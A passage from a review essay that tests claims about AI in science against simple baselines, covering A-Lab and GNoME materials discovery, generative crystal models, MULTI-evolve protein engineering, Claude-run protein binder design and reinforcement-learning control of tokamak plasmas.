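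The two versions are easy to tell apart with X-rays. The regular arrangement would produce an additional peak at about 21 degrees, and A-Lab's measurement had no such peak. The structure file that the A-Lab team published for this product also had the metals mixed at random, although the team's claim was about the ordered compound. A further clue is the width of the crystal's repeating unit, which in a random mixture should lie between the widths for the two pure oxides, in proportion to the amounts:

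*expected width = (0.75 × 4.214) + (0.25 × 4.172) ≈ 4.203 ångströms*

The structure file gave a width of 4.203 ångströms. A-Lab had apparently made the right mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, but not a new compound.

X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of a compound. The two versions of the target MgTi₂NiO₆ have almost identical patterns, so A-Lab might have made the new, ordered one. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known, disordered one because they saw no evidence in the data for the other. They had to work from numbers traced off published graphs and did not claim their fits were final. But they inspected every product, so their findings about A-Lab, unlike those about GNoME, don't depend on a sample.

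Their finding would have been easy to anticipate. Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, ran an automatic search that found a geometrically similar crystal in the ICSD for each of the 43 products within seconds. A similar crystal may contain different elements, so this doesn't prove that all 43 were known, but the team could have used the matches as a starting point for checking.

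### The correction in Nature

Gerbrand Ceder, who led A-Lab with Yan Zeng, replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he published more data to support the results. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who had no part in either paper, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication and that a knowledgeable human was still needed to work out what the robots had made.

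*Nature* corrected the paper in 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They explain that they called the materials novel because the platform's prediction software had not encountered them before, and that other scientists may already have known about some of them. The title no longer includes the word "novel" and now refers to "inorganic materials". The team removed one compound that had mistakenly been in the platform's training data, then reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

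In the correction, the A-Lab team mostly changed what it was claiming. It now counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so a powder that Leeman and colleagues identified as a known disordered oxide can also be one of A-Lab's 36 successes. The team no longer claims that the compounds were new to science. The two groups still disagree about some of the poor fits, because the A-Lab team says that all 36 patterns make sense only if the target is present. Even so, the robotic laboratory can usually make a compound it has no recipe for, which is useful in itself. Unlike the withdrawn MIT paper on AI and materials research, A-Lab's paper also came with data that critics could re-examine.

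### How much of GNoME would be disordered

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, tried to measure the problem across whole databases. They trained a model on the ICSD to predict, from a chemical formula alone, whether two or more elements will share positions. It was right about 90% of the time. The model predicted disorder in 39–47% of Materials Project entries, about the same as in the ICSD, and in 80–84% of GNoME's stable crystals.

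This estimate is itself a model's prediction about predicted compounds, and a model that is 90% accurate on known compounds may do worse on unfamiliar ones. A disordered compound can also be new. Still, the estimate agrees with Cheetham and Seshadri's symmetry statistics. Di Gianluca and colleagues have since tested the model in the laboratory by trying to make 14 compounds to which it gave more than a 50% chance of disorder. None formed in the predicted structure, and nine produced a related, disordered structure.

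*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) points out that researchers who leave disordered crystals out of their reference set will routinely mistake ordered versions of those crystals for discoveries. Such a reference set serves as a weak baseline because it omits much of what chemists have already made.

### Simple substitution as a baseline

GNoME mostly altered known crystals, but a newer kind of AI system generates new ones from scratch, much as an image generator produces pictures. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025), who had both worked on the A-Lab paper, compared four of these systems with two conventional methods to find out what the newer approach adds.

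Szymanski and Bartel's stronger baseline was ion exchange, which takes a known stable crystal and replaces one or more of its elements with others that often play the same role. Calcium titanium oxide might become strontium titanium oxide, for instance. The probability of each swap comes from patterns in the ICSD. The weaker baseline put random elements into known structures and kept the results whose electric charges could balance. From each method, they took 500 crystals that were not in the Materials Project and used DFT to see which were stable.

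| Method | Type | Stable, of 500 new crystals | Share of output that was new | New structure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | Conventional | 9.2% | 72.4% | 0% |
| MatterGen | Generative AI | 3.0% | 91.8% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | Generative AI | 2.4% | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | Generative AI | 2.0% | 38.2% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | Generative AI | 1.8% | 96.0% | 8.2% |
| Random enumeration | Conventional | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0% |

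Ion exchange repeated known crystals more often than most of the AI systems did, but that doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying the stable share by the new share gives about 67 new and stable crystals per 1,000 attempts for ion exchange, compared with about 28 for Microsoft's MatterGen.

MatterGen's developers had reported a success rate of about 38%, compared with Szymanski and Bartel's 3%. The figures differ mainly because the developers counted a crystal as stable if it was within 100 meV per atom of the hull, while Szymanski and Bartel required it to be on the hull. The looser rule has some justification, since chemists do make slightly unstable crystals. Neither figure measures how many of the crystals a laboratory could produce.

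The generative systems did better in some ways. They could produce new types of structure, which ion exchange by design cannot do, although none of the new types in the test was stable. They also gained more from filtering. When Szymanski and Bartel used another neural network to discard crystals that looked unstable, the stable share rose to 22.4% for FTCP and 17.0% for CrystaLLM, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange. MatterGen and CDVAE stayed below 9%.

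Third, FTCP was better at targeting a specific band gap, an electronic property that affects how a material conducts electricity and absorbs light. It came close to the target in 61.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange. But only 3.0% of FTCP's crystals in that test were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange. When the goal was a crystal that strongly resists compression, random enumeration with a neural-network filter beat both.

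Training on a larger database also raised MatterGen's stable share from 3.0% to 5.4%. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) later ran the same tests on both conventional methods and a set of generative models, and reported that the best models were beginning to balance novelty and stability better than either conventional method. Ion exchange was a strong baseline in early 2025, but it may not keep its lead. Both comparisons also rely on calculations for ordered crystals, so disorder could make the results unreliable for every method.

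GNoME combined the two approaches, using substitution to propose most of its candidates and neural networks to select them. The filtering results suggest that this combination is sensible, and that AI has helped this field at least as much by selecting crystals as by inventing them.

### How many predictions become compounds

Later experiments have so far matched few of GNoME's predictions. Merchant and colleagues' 736 matches equal about 0.2% of their 381,000 stable crystals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists seventeen GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made, some of which may be among the 736. These numbers aren't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the predicted crystals. They also don't show that GNoME sped up discovery, since the experimenters behind the 736 matches found their crystals without its help.

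Di Gianluca and colleagues reported their failures as well as their successes, which makes it possible to calculate a success rate. They chose 34 predicted compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases, melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays. Eight formed an ordered compound with the right composition, though two of these had a different atomic arrangement from the one predicted to be most stable. Most of the others formed disordered crystals or separated into several compounds.

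Three of the eight were already known. One was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical", and the team found the earlier reports only after a more thorough search. By the strictest standard, the 34 attempts produced three new compounds. The targets didn't come from GNoME, so this rate doesn't directly apply to it. But so many of GNoME's crystals are likely to be disordered that there is little reason to expect a higher rate from an unfiltered selection.

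The same team found that all eight of its successes were among the eleven targets that met three criteria: a low predicted risk of disorder, stability in one particular database, and atoms that would stay in place when slightly disturbed. The team chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria need testing on new compounds. Schlesinger and colleagues tested four other filters, machine-learning models that predict whether a compound can be made, and found that their predictions were generally too optimistic.

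Chemists who select their targets carefully set a high standard for comparison. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a 2015 project in which Gautier and colleagues used DFT and analogies with known compounds to search a single, well-understood chemical family. Gautier's group tried to make 16 of the predicted compounds, and 15 formed as expected at compositions nobody had reported. Another group took a similar approach to sulphides and selenides and made none of its 15 candidates. A success rate therefore reflects the choice of targets as much as the method of prediction.

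There is much less evidence about whether these compounds are useful. The counts above show only that a compound exists, and X-rays can't show whether it would improve a battery. MatterGen's developers did measure a property. They asked the model for a crystal with a certain resistance to compression, had the proposed compound made, and measured a value within 20% of the prediction. The compound was TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The sample was disordered, and chemists had first made that disordered form in 1971.

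## Reanalysis of the same data: protein engineering

A team at the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, made proteins that worked far better than the ones it started from. Critics accept this result, whereas the chemists who inspected A-Lab's powders doubted that the laboratory had made anything new. The disagreement here is about why the method worked. The team gave much of the credit to a neural network that had supposedly learned how mutations interact. Three other researchers fitted a model that only adds up the separate effects of mutations to the same data, and got almost exactly the same predictions.

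### Directed evolution and the additive model

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and a mutation swaps one amino acid for another. Even a short chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. In directed evolution, they make many mutated copies of a protein, measure how well each one works, keep the best and repeat. Once they have several helpful mutations, the obvious next step is to combine them in one protein.

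Combining mutations may not work because of epistasis, where a mutation's effect depends on the other mutations present. For example, two changes at sites that touch in the folded protein may help only as a pair, or may cancel each other out. The additive model leaves out epistasis and predicts a variant's change by summing the changes that each of its mutations causes alone. Like the addition formula for gene activity, it can serve as a null model.

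Mutations often multiply a protein's activity, so researchers commonly do the adding on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that mutation A makes an enzyme 4 times as active as the original protein (the "wild type"), B makes it 2 times as active and C makes it 8 times as active. If each has the same proportional effect in any company, the triple mutant will be 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 times as active. Counting in doublings, which are logarithms to base 2, turns this into a sum:

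*predicted change = 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 doublings*

*epistasis = measured change − predicted change*

If the triple mutant is 128 times as active, the measured change is 7 doublings and the epistasis is 7 − 6 = +1, so the combination is more active than the mutations' separate effects predict. If the triple mutant is only 16 times as active, the epistasis is 4 − 6 = −2, so the combination is less active than predicted, though still twice as active as C alone.

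The choice of scale matters, because a ceiling on activity can look like an interaction between mutations. *Determinants of metal import and specificity in a bacterial transporter* describes a protein that carries manganese into cells. Adding the effects of single mutations predicted its activity poorly. The fit improved when the researchers assumed that the effects add up to a hidden total, and that measured activity is an S-shaped function of this total. Additive effects could then explain the activity of most variants. A neural network that predicts such data better than plain addition may therefore have learned only this S-shaped function, and not any interactions between mutations.

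### What MULTI-evolve claimed

The Arc Institute's method, MULTI-evolve, appeared in *Science* in 2026. As Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* describes it, the method has three steps:

1. Find about 15 to 20 helpful mutations, either by laboratory screening or with protein language models, which are neural networks trained on the sequences of natural proteins.
2. Make and measure the pairwise combinations of these mutations. There are 105 possible pairs of 15 mutations and 190 pairs of 20.
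3. Train a neural network on the single and double mutants, use it to predict the best combinations of five or more, and make a few of those.

The team said that double mutants "reveal epistasis", and that these patterns "teach models the rules for how mutations combine". It applied the method to three proteins. The best variant of dCasRx, a protein that binds RNA, was 9.8 times as good as the original at its task. An antibody bound its target 2.7 times as tightly, and cells produced 6.5 times as much of it. The largest gain was for APEX, an enzyme that biologists use to tag the proteins near it in a cell, with one variant 256 times as active as the wild type.

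APEX also had a stronger baseline, an improved version called APEX2. The Arc Institute reported that the new variant was 256 times as active as APEX and 4.8 times as active as APEX2. MULTI-evolve's language models had picked out a mutation called A134P, which alone raises activity 53-fold, and 53 × 4.8 is about 256. But APEX2 already contains A134P. According to *Deciphering Spatial Protein–Protein Interactions in Brain Using Proximity Labeling*, APEX2's developers engineered it by directed evolution in yeast. So most of the 256-fold gain came from a mutation that biologists were already using, and the 4.8-fold gain is the better measure of what the new method added.

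### The same predictions from addition

The MULTI-evolve paper did not compare the neural network with an additive model. In *Additive baselines furnish no evidence for epistasis learning by MULTI-evolve*, Visani, Verma and DeWitt (2026) made this comparison using the original code and data.

DeWitt Lab reports that the correlation between the network's predictions and the additive model's was above 0.999 across all the APEX variants with five to nine mutations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of predictions rise and fall in perfect proportion. The results for the other two proteins were similar. A laboratory that used the additive model to choose its variants would therefore have chosen nearly the same ones.

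Visani and colleagues tested whether the small remaining differences captured any real epistasis. The network did no better than addition on measurements that neither model had used in training, and it did not even reproduce the epistasis in its training data.

The third piece of evidence concerns a benchmark in the original paper. The Arc team trained its networks on published measurements of other proteins. Predictions for complex variants improved when the team added double mutants to the single mutants in the training data, and improved again when it added triple mutants. The team took this as a sign that the networks were learning interactions. However, adding variants also makes the training set larger, which helps an additive model too.

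An idealised example gives an idea of how much. Suppose there are 15 mutations with no epistasis at all, the wild type's activity is known exactly, and every other measurement has the same typical random error. With single mutants only, each mutation's effect comes from one measurement, and a prediction for a five-mutation variant combines five of these errors:

*typical error of the prediction = √5 ≈ 2.2 times the error of one measurement*

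When all 105 double mutants are added, each mutation appears in 15 measurements instead of one, so much of the random error averages out. Fitting the additive model to all 120 variants by linear regression reduces the typical error of the same prediction to about 0.5 times the error of one measurement. The prediction becomes four times as accurate, even though there are no interactions to learn. When Visani and colleagues fitted an additive model to the real benchmark data, it reproduced the pattern the Arc team had reported.

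Visani and colleagues write that "the engineering success is real", and that it came from mutations whose effects were close enough to additive. Combining the best single mutations has been a standard strategy for decades. AI may still deserve credit for the first step, finding helpful mutations. In tests on 73 datasets, the Arc team's combination of language models found about 20 on average, compared with about 11 for any one model. A reviewer for Arcadia Science, which comments publicly on new biology papers, suggested that this was the project's biggest success.

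Arcadia also pointed out that the Arc team measured each combination of mutations only once, so its data can't separate epistasis from measurement error. Visani and colleagues could therefore show that the network had learned nothing beyond addition, but not how much epistasis there was to learn. Two of them discussed their findings in an interview that accompanied Brüne (2026), in *Complex claims require simple baselines*. The Arc team does not appear to have replied publicly.

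### How often addition is enough

Some proteins do show clear epistasis, such as TEM-1, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin-like antibiotics. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* compares two models on about 4,000 double mutants. Adding the effects of the two single mutations gave predictions that correlated with the measurements at less than 0.88, while a model based on the protein's stability reached more than 0.93. Stability matters because a protein may tolerate one mutation that weakens its structure but unfold with two.

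*Enhancing prediction accuracy for enzyme activity engineering through sequence co-evolution* built 21 combinations of seven mutations that had each increased the output of an enzyme-driven process by 2% to 51%. The best combination increased output by 52%, only one percentage point more than the best single mutation. A team that assumed the mutations' effects would add up would have wasted most of the work of building these combinations.

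Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. *Response to "Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple"* reanalysed 20 datasets and found that interactions among three or more mutations contributed almost nothing in any of them. Other biologists objected to its method. Even if the finding holds, interactions between pairs could still matter, as they do in TEM-1.

A machine-learning model can also beat addition. *Machine-learning prediction of affinity and epistasis* reports a model that predicts how tightly one protein binds another. Its direct predictions for double mutants had a correlation of 0.93 with the measurements, compared with 0.87 for the sums of its predictions for the single mutants. This is the right comparison for a claim about epistasis, because the two sets of predictions differ only in whether they allow for interactions between mutations. But the test included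 only ten double mutants.

*Simple baselines rival protein language models in mutation-dense design of function tasks* (Talpir and Fleishman, 2026) tested protein language models more broadly, using datasets that measured many combinations of mutations. It examined whether the models could predict complex variants from simpler ones. The language models performed similarly regardless of size or design, and none consistently beat conventional methods. When they had no measurements of the protein to learn from, they distinguished working variants from broken ones about as well as older methods that compare related natural proteins.

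Evaluations of newer systems have begun to include additive baselines, but not always where they would be most informative. *ProTEUS* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a model already trained on 182 large sets of mutation measurements. The model predicted complex variants from simpler ones with an average correlation of 0.448, against 0.295 for MULTI-evolve, but this comparison does not show whether it beats the best available alternative. The paper used an additive model in a separate test, a simulated search for the best variant in each of 17 datasets, and ProTEUS did better in every round.

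That win is encouraging, but it doesn't show that ProTEUS had learned epistasis. The additive model could use only measurements from the current search, while ProTEUS also had its earlier training, which may have helped it predict the effects of untested single mutations. In the laboratory, the team improved an enzyme 4.5-fold with one mutation, 8.9-fold with two and 14-fold with three, but purely additive effects could also produce a rising series like this.

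MULTI-evolve's benchmark has become a test for AI research agents. In *PACEvolve++*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) had an agent write and improve programs that predict complex variants from single and double mutants. Their main comparison shows which way of training the agent worked best, but not whether the resulting programs predict better than addition.

### The cost of a good-enough protein

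Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, co-wrote an optimistic article about machine learning for directed evolution about five years ago. The follow-up, *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution* (Wittmann, 2026), argues that the usual method has hardly changed since. Linear regression, which makes the same predictions as combining helpful mutations, has repeatedly proved about as useful as the newest models.

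Wittmann blames a mismatch of goals. Machine-learning researchers try to find the best protein, while protein engineers need one that is good enough, within a budget and a deadline. The usual benchmarks measure only the accuracy of predictions, not the cost of acting on them.

DNA is the main expense they miss. To test a protein, a laboratory needs DNA that encodes it. In the traditional approach, the laboratory copies the gene with a deliberately inaccurate chemical process called error-prone PCR, which scatters random mutations through the copies. This requires only two short pieces of DNA, called primers, to make practically unlimited variants for a whole project. A machine-learning model instead produces a list of particular variants, and a supplier has to synthesise DNA for each one.

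Wittmann compared suppliers' prices in May 2026. For the price of 14 primers, a laboratory could buy a pool of at most 100 short made-to-order DNA strands, or 11 short genes. The same 14 primers could make seven separate sets of mutants. Even if each set covered only the 19 possible changes at one position, that would give 133 variants, and error-prone PCR would give far more. These assumptions favour machine learning, because they pair expensive primers with cheap made-to-order DNA. With more realistic lengths, a pool of 100 strands would cost as much as 74 primers.

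Well-chosen variants can repay this cost if testing is expensive. *Unified sampling framework and benchmarking of sequence- and structure-based protein models* reports a laboratory comparison on an enzyme called TEV protease. Of the variants designed by machine learning, 39.3% were at least as active as the wild type, compared with 6.1% of those from error-prone PCR. Suppose, with invented prices, that a made-to-order variant costs $20, a random one costs almost nothing, and testing either costs $1:

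*cost per success, made to order = $21 ÷ 0.393 ≈ $53*

*cost per success, random = $1 ÷ 0.061 ≈ $16*

The random method is cheaper despite its much lower success rate. If each test costs $100 instead, the figures are about $305 for machine learning and $1,640 for the random method. Wittmann makes the same exception for expensive tests, and another for proteins whose mutations are known to interact strongly. But Wittmann thinks most tests are cheap enough that the traditional approach can find similar proteins for less money.

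As a remedy, Wittmann proposes using AI to choose the recipe for a cheap random library, such as its mutation rate or mix of DNA building blocks, and leaving the individual variants to chance. A few groups have already tried this. The proteins follow the model's predictions less closely, but a laboratory can make and test far more of them.

### Designing proteins from scratch

Directed evolution was already very effective before machine learning, so a new method has to be very good to improve on it. Wittmann contrasts this with de novo design, the creation of proteins that don't resemble any natural one. Older software such as Rosetta, which relies largely on energy calculations, could do this but had low success rates. AI tools are much more successful and at least as easy to use, and have largely replaced it. Wittmann gives a similar explanation for the success of AlphaFold, the AI system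 that predicts protein structures.

The improvement is clearest for binders, proteins designed to stick to a chosen target, which are useful in drugs and diagnostic tests. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find some that bound. Recent methods find them among tens or hundreds. A different baseline could not easily eliminate a difference that large.

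Laboratory tests are essential here because a computed success rate depends heavily on which program does the scoring. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used several structure-prediction models to score older designs with known laboratory results. Each model's top 1% contained a largely different set of the true binders.

Shanehsazzadeh's project at Anthropic tested whether an AI agent could run the whole design process. Two versions of Claude, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 targets, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of instructions. Over one to two days, Claude researched the targets, chose where a binder should attach to each one, installed and ran the design software, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each run. Two outside laboratories then made and tested every design.

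One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success on 14 targets. The rate varied from 72 of 90 designs on TREM2 to none of 90 on a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose. Several earlier design efforts had reported no binders for TNFα, a target of several approved drugs, but here 12 of 150 designs bound it. Shanehsazzadeh reported the failures too, so the 27% has a known denominator.

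### What Claude's binders are compared with

Claude designed the proteins with existing open-source tools, including RFdiffusion and BoltzGen. The drop from tens of thousands of designs to tens is therefore evidence of how well the tools work, and most of it happened before Claude used them. Measuring what Claude added requires knowing how well the same tools do without it.

The closest available comparison is with six open design competitions run by Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories. Teams of experts and non-experts had entered designs for the same targets, and Adaptyv had tested the designs with the same kind of measurement.

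| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv, which sells testing services to protein designers, wrote that Claude had surpassed the hit rates of all its competitions, but on the last two targets the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For RBX1, Anthropic had the competition's winning protein remade and tested beside Claude's. Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the winner in that test, although the gap was smaller when Shanehsazzadeh combined the measurements from both laboratories.

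Claude and the competitors worked under different conditions. Claude's reading list included results from four of the competitions, so it could learn from what had worked. Its instructions also contained an expert's knowledge of how to run such a project, including which tools to use and how to score the designs. The competitors had different budgets, and some were beginners. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matched project with human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat them.

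Two other results suggest that much of the success came from the tools. Adaptyv had separately tested ten TREM2 designs that another automated system produced with one of the same open-source programs, and nine bound. Of the ten designs that Claude ranked highest in each of its three TREM2 runs, ten, nine and ten bound. Claude's rankings also did no better than sorting the designs by recalculated versions of the structure-prediction scores it had mainly relied on. On a measure of how well a ranking puts binders first, where a random order would get 0.35, Claude's order got 0.48 and the recalculated scores got 0.52.

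These free tools are now a strong baseline for binder design. An agent that runs them has less room to raise the success rate than the tools had when they replaced the screening of tens of thousands of designs. It has more room to save labour, because a specialist normally spends days choosing, installing and supervising software for each project. Measuring that saving would require a different experiment, in which experts and agents use the same tools on the same targets and researchers record the hours and money each group spends.

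## Tests on working machines: controlling fusion plasma

Saving specialists' time is also the main benefit claimed for one of the best-known uses of AI in physics. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network to control the magnets of an experimental fusion machine, and it worked both in simulation and on the real machine. Finding out whether it is better than an existing controller, however, requires running both on the same task.

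### How a tokamak holds its plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which physicists heat hydrogen until it becomes a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. They hope to produce energy by making the nuclei fuse. The hot plasma must not touch the walls, so magnetic fields hold it in place. One set of coils provides the main field around the ring. Another set, the poloidal field coils, moves the plasma and shapes its cross-section.

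A plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section holds heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If the plasma drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows within milliseconds unless the coils correct it. Losing control can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that may damage the machine.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describe three parts of conventional control:

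1. Before the experiment, engineers calculate the coil currents and voltages that should produce the shape they want.
2. During the experiment, a program estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors around the vessel, because no sensor measures the shape directly.
3. Feedback loops compare the plasma's position, shape and electric current with their targets, and adjust the coils to correct any error.

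Most feedback loops use a formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

*correction = (P × present error) + (I × accumulated error) + (D × rate of change of the error)*

Engineers choose the numbers P, I and D for each loop. The accumulated error matters because the calculated currents are never quite right. Suppose the plasma needs 10 extra units of push to stay on target, and P supplies 5 units per centimetre of error. With P alone, the plasma would settle 2 cm off target, because only an error of that size produces 10 units. The I term grows as long as any error remains, until it supplies all 10 units and the error disappears.

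Each coil affects several features of the plasma's shape at once, so engineers usually calculate how the shape responds to each coil, then invert the calculation to find the combination of coils that corrects a given error. Wai, Boyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* that this approach is popular because it is simple, easy to interpret and easy for operators to tune. Degrave and colleagues accept that conventional controllers usually work well, but say that each new shape requires substantial effort and expertise.

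### One network for 19 coils

Degrave and colleagues replaced the separate loops with one neural network. It received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements along with the targets, and set the voltages of all 19 control coils on the Swiss tokamak TCV, 10,000 times a second.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high numerical reward, in this case for keeping the plasma close to its targets. Training used 5,000 parallel copies of a physics simulation and generally took one to three days. The team varied the simulated plasma's properties and added noise and delays to prepare the network for conditions it might meet on the real machine. The network then ran on TCV without further adjustment. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the network a fraction of a second later.

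In the first demonstration, the network raised the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and returned it to a state from which it could be shut down safely. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, within the 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm that the team considered acceptable. Typical shape errors were 0.65 to 1.6 cm for networks trained for more complicated shapes, including a very tall plasma, a reversed D and a "snowflake", which spreads the plasma's exhaust over several places on the wall.

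The most unusual result was a pair of "droplets", two separate plasmas in the same vessel, which the network held for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. Degrave and colleagues write that existing methods could "probably" do this too, but only after a lot of work on coil currents, shape estimates and feedback settings. Their method needed a new starting state and a new reward.

Success on TCV is much stronger evidence than success in simulation. The real machine has faults that a simulation may leave out or get wrong, such as power supplies that stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction.

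### Engineers' time as the baseline

The errors above are distances from a target, and Degrave and colleagues did not run a conventional controller on the same sequences for comparison. Conventional controllers could already produce most of the shapes. In 2019, for example, researchers published a conventional method for controlling snowflakes on TCV. The paper's main claim is therefore "a notable reduction in design effort", and a fair test of it would compare the engineers' time each approach required. The paper does not report those hours for either approach.

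Their method needed a lot of skilled work too. In the workshop slides *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) notes that the simulator required a lot of physics and engineering knowledge, that the team had to upgrade it before training succeeded, and that stability required several rounds of reward design. Much of this work comes before the first experiment, so the method has a break-even point, as the neural networks for fluid equations do. That point depends on how many plasma shapes a laboratory wants.

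As a made-up example, if the AI approach takes 800 extra hours to set up but then needs 20 hours per shape instead of 100, it makes up the extra setup time after 800 ÷ (100 − 20) = 10 shapes. The approach would therefore suit TCV, which exists to try out different shapes, better than a power plant that runs the same shape for years.

AI controllers also depend on conventional ones. On TCV, the conventional controller still had to start the plasma. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) trained its controller for China's HL-3 tokamak in a simulation that was itself trained on past experiments under PID control. A laboratory that adopts such a method saves future tuning work, but it has already had to build the conventional system.

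### The follow-up on TCV

Much of the same team returned to the problem in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). They say several drawbacks had limited the method's uptake, and they work on three of them: the difficulty of designing a reward that leads to accurate control, errors that persist after the plasma has settled, and long training times.

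The original 2022 reward was at its maximum once the shape was within about half a centimetre of its target, so greater accuracy earned nothing more. Tracey and colleagues made the reward stricter. On the simple task of holding a steady shape, this reduced the average error in simulation from 0.567 to 0.201 cm. The paper's "65% improvement in shape accuracy" therefore compares the new AI controller with one trained on the 2022 reward, not with a conventional controller.

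They then ran the same task on TCV:

| AI controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but did worse on the TCV machine, where the error was 29% lower than the earlier controller's with the stricter reward and 42% lower without it. Each figure comes from a single experiment, and Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range they had trained for. In a snowflake experiment, a stricter reward roughly halved the error in the position of key points in the magnetic field, but the plasma became unstable and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the network took over.

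The persistent error arose because the 2022 network responded only to its present inputs. It had no record of past errors, and so nothing equivalent to the I term. Tracey and colleagues calculated the average error in the plasma's current since the start of the run and gave it to the network as an extra input. In simulation, this considerably reduced the persistent error in the current, though the shape errors rose slightly.

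Training also became faster. Previously, the network had to get through the early stages of a long experiment before it could practise the later ones. Splitting the experiment into three parts and practising them in parallel cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10.

Tracey and colleagues say these changes narrow the accuracy gap between AI and classical controllers. They did not test a classical controller on the same tasks, so they don't say how much of the gap remains. Tracey's slides suggest one reason for a gap. Integral control should in principle remove a steady error completely, whereas a learned controller is not certain to do so when something disturbs the plasma.

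### DIII-D and EAST

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning on several other tokamaks. At DIII-D, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) switched from the standard shape controller to trained neural networks partway through experiments. One network kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm in most cases, although the height of a key point at the plasma's edge was typically about 4 cm off. Each network took less than a day to train and needed no tuning on the machine. The standard controller estimates the shape in real time and applies PID control, but the team did not measure its accuracy on the same targets.

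A later DIII-D project, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), is relevant to how much work each plasma shape requires. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues trained a single network on 120 shapes so that it could follow changing targets and tolerate missing sensors. In simulation, its average error on a new shape was about 2 cm. The test on the real machine was only a qualitative demonstration.

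The EAST tokamak in Hefei, China, has superconducting coils that respond slowly. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, Wang and Wang claim in their abstract that AI control is more accurate than PID, but their table of experimental results lists only four runs, all under AI control. PID controlled the first three seconds of the experiment before the AI took over, but they report no corresponding error for PID and don't discuss its tuning. The first AI run ended after 2.06 seconds, when the current in one coil exceeded a safety limit. After the researchers adjusted the network's inputs, it completed a full experiment with some loss of accuracy.

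### Direct comparisons on EXL-50U

Two experiments on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN, did include a conventional controller. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared one run under AI control with one under a conventional PID controller. The AI controller kept the plasma closer to the right distance from the centre of the machine, with an average error of 0.5 cm against 1.6 cm for PID, but PID held the plasma's current more steadily.

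The baseline was the machine's usual set of independent PID loops. Their position error was mostly a constant offset, which a PID controller's integral term should remove, so better tuning might have closed much of the gap.

Guo and colleagues also try to compare working time, which is rare. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, and they say manual PID tuning typically takes "days to weeks". But they didn't time any tuning themselves, and the training figure is only computer time, which leaves out the hours people spent building the simulation and designing the reward.

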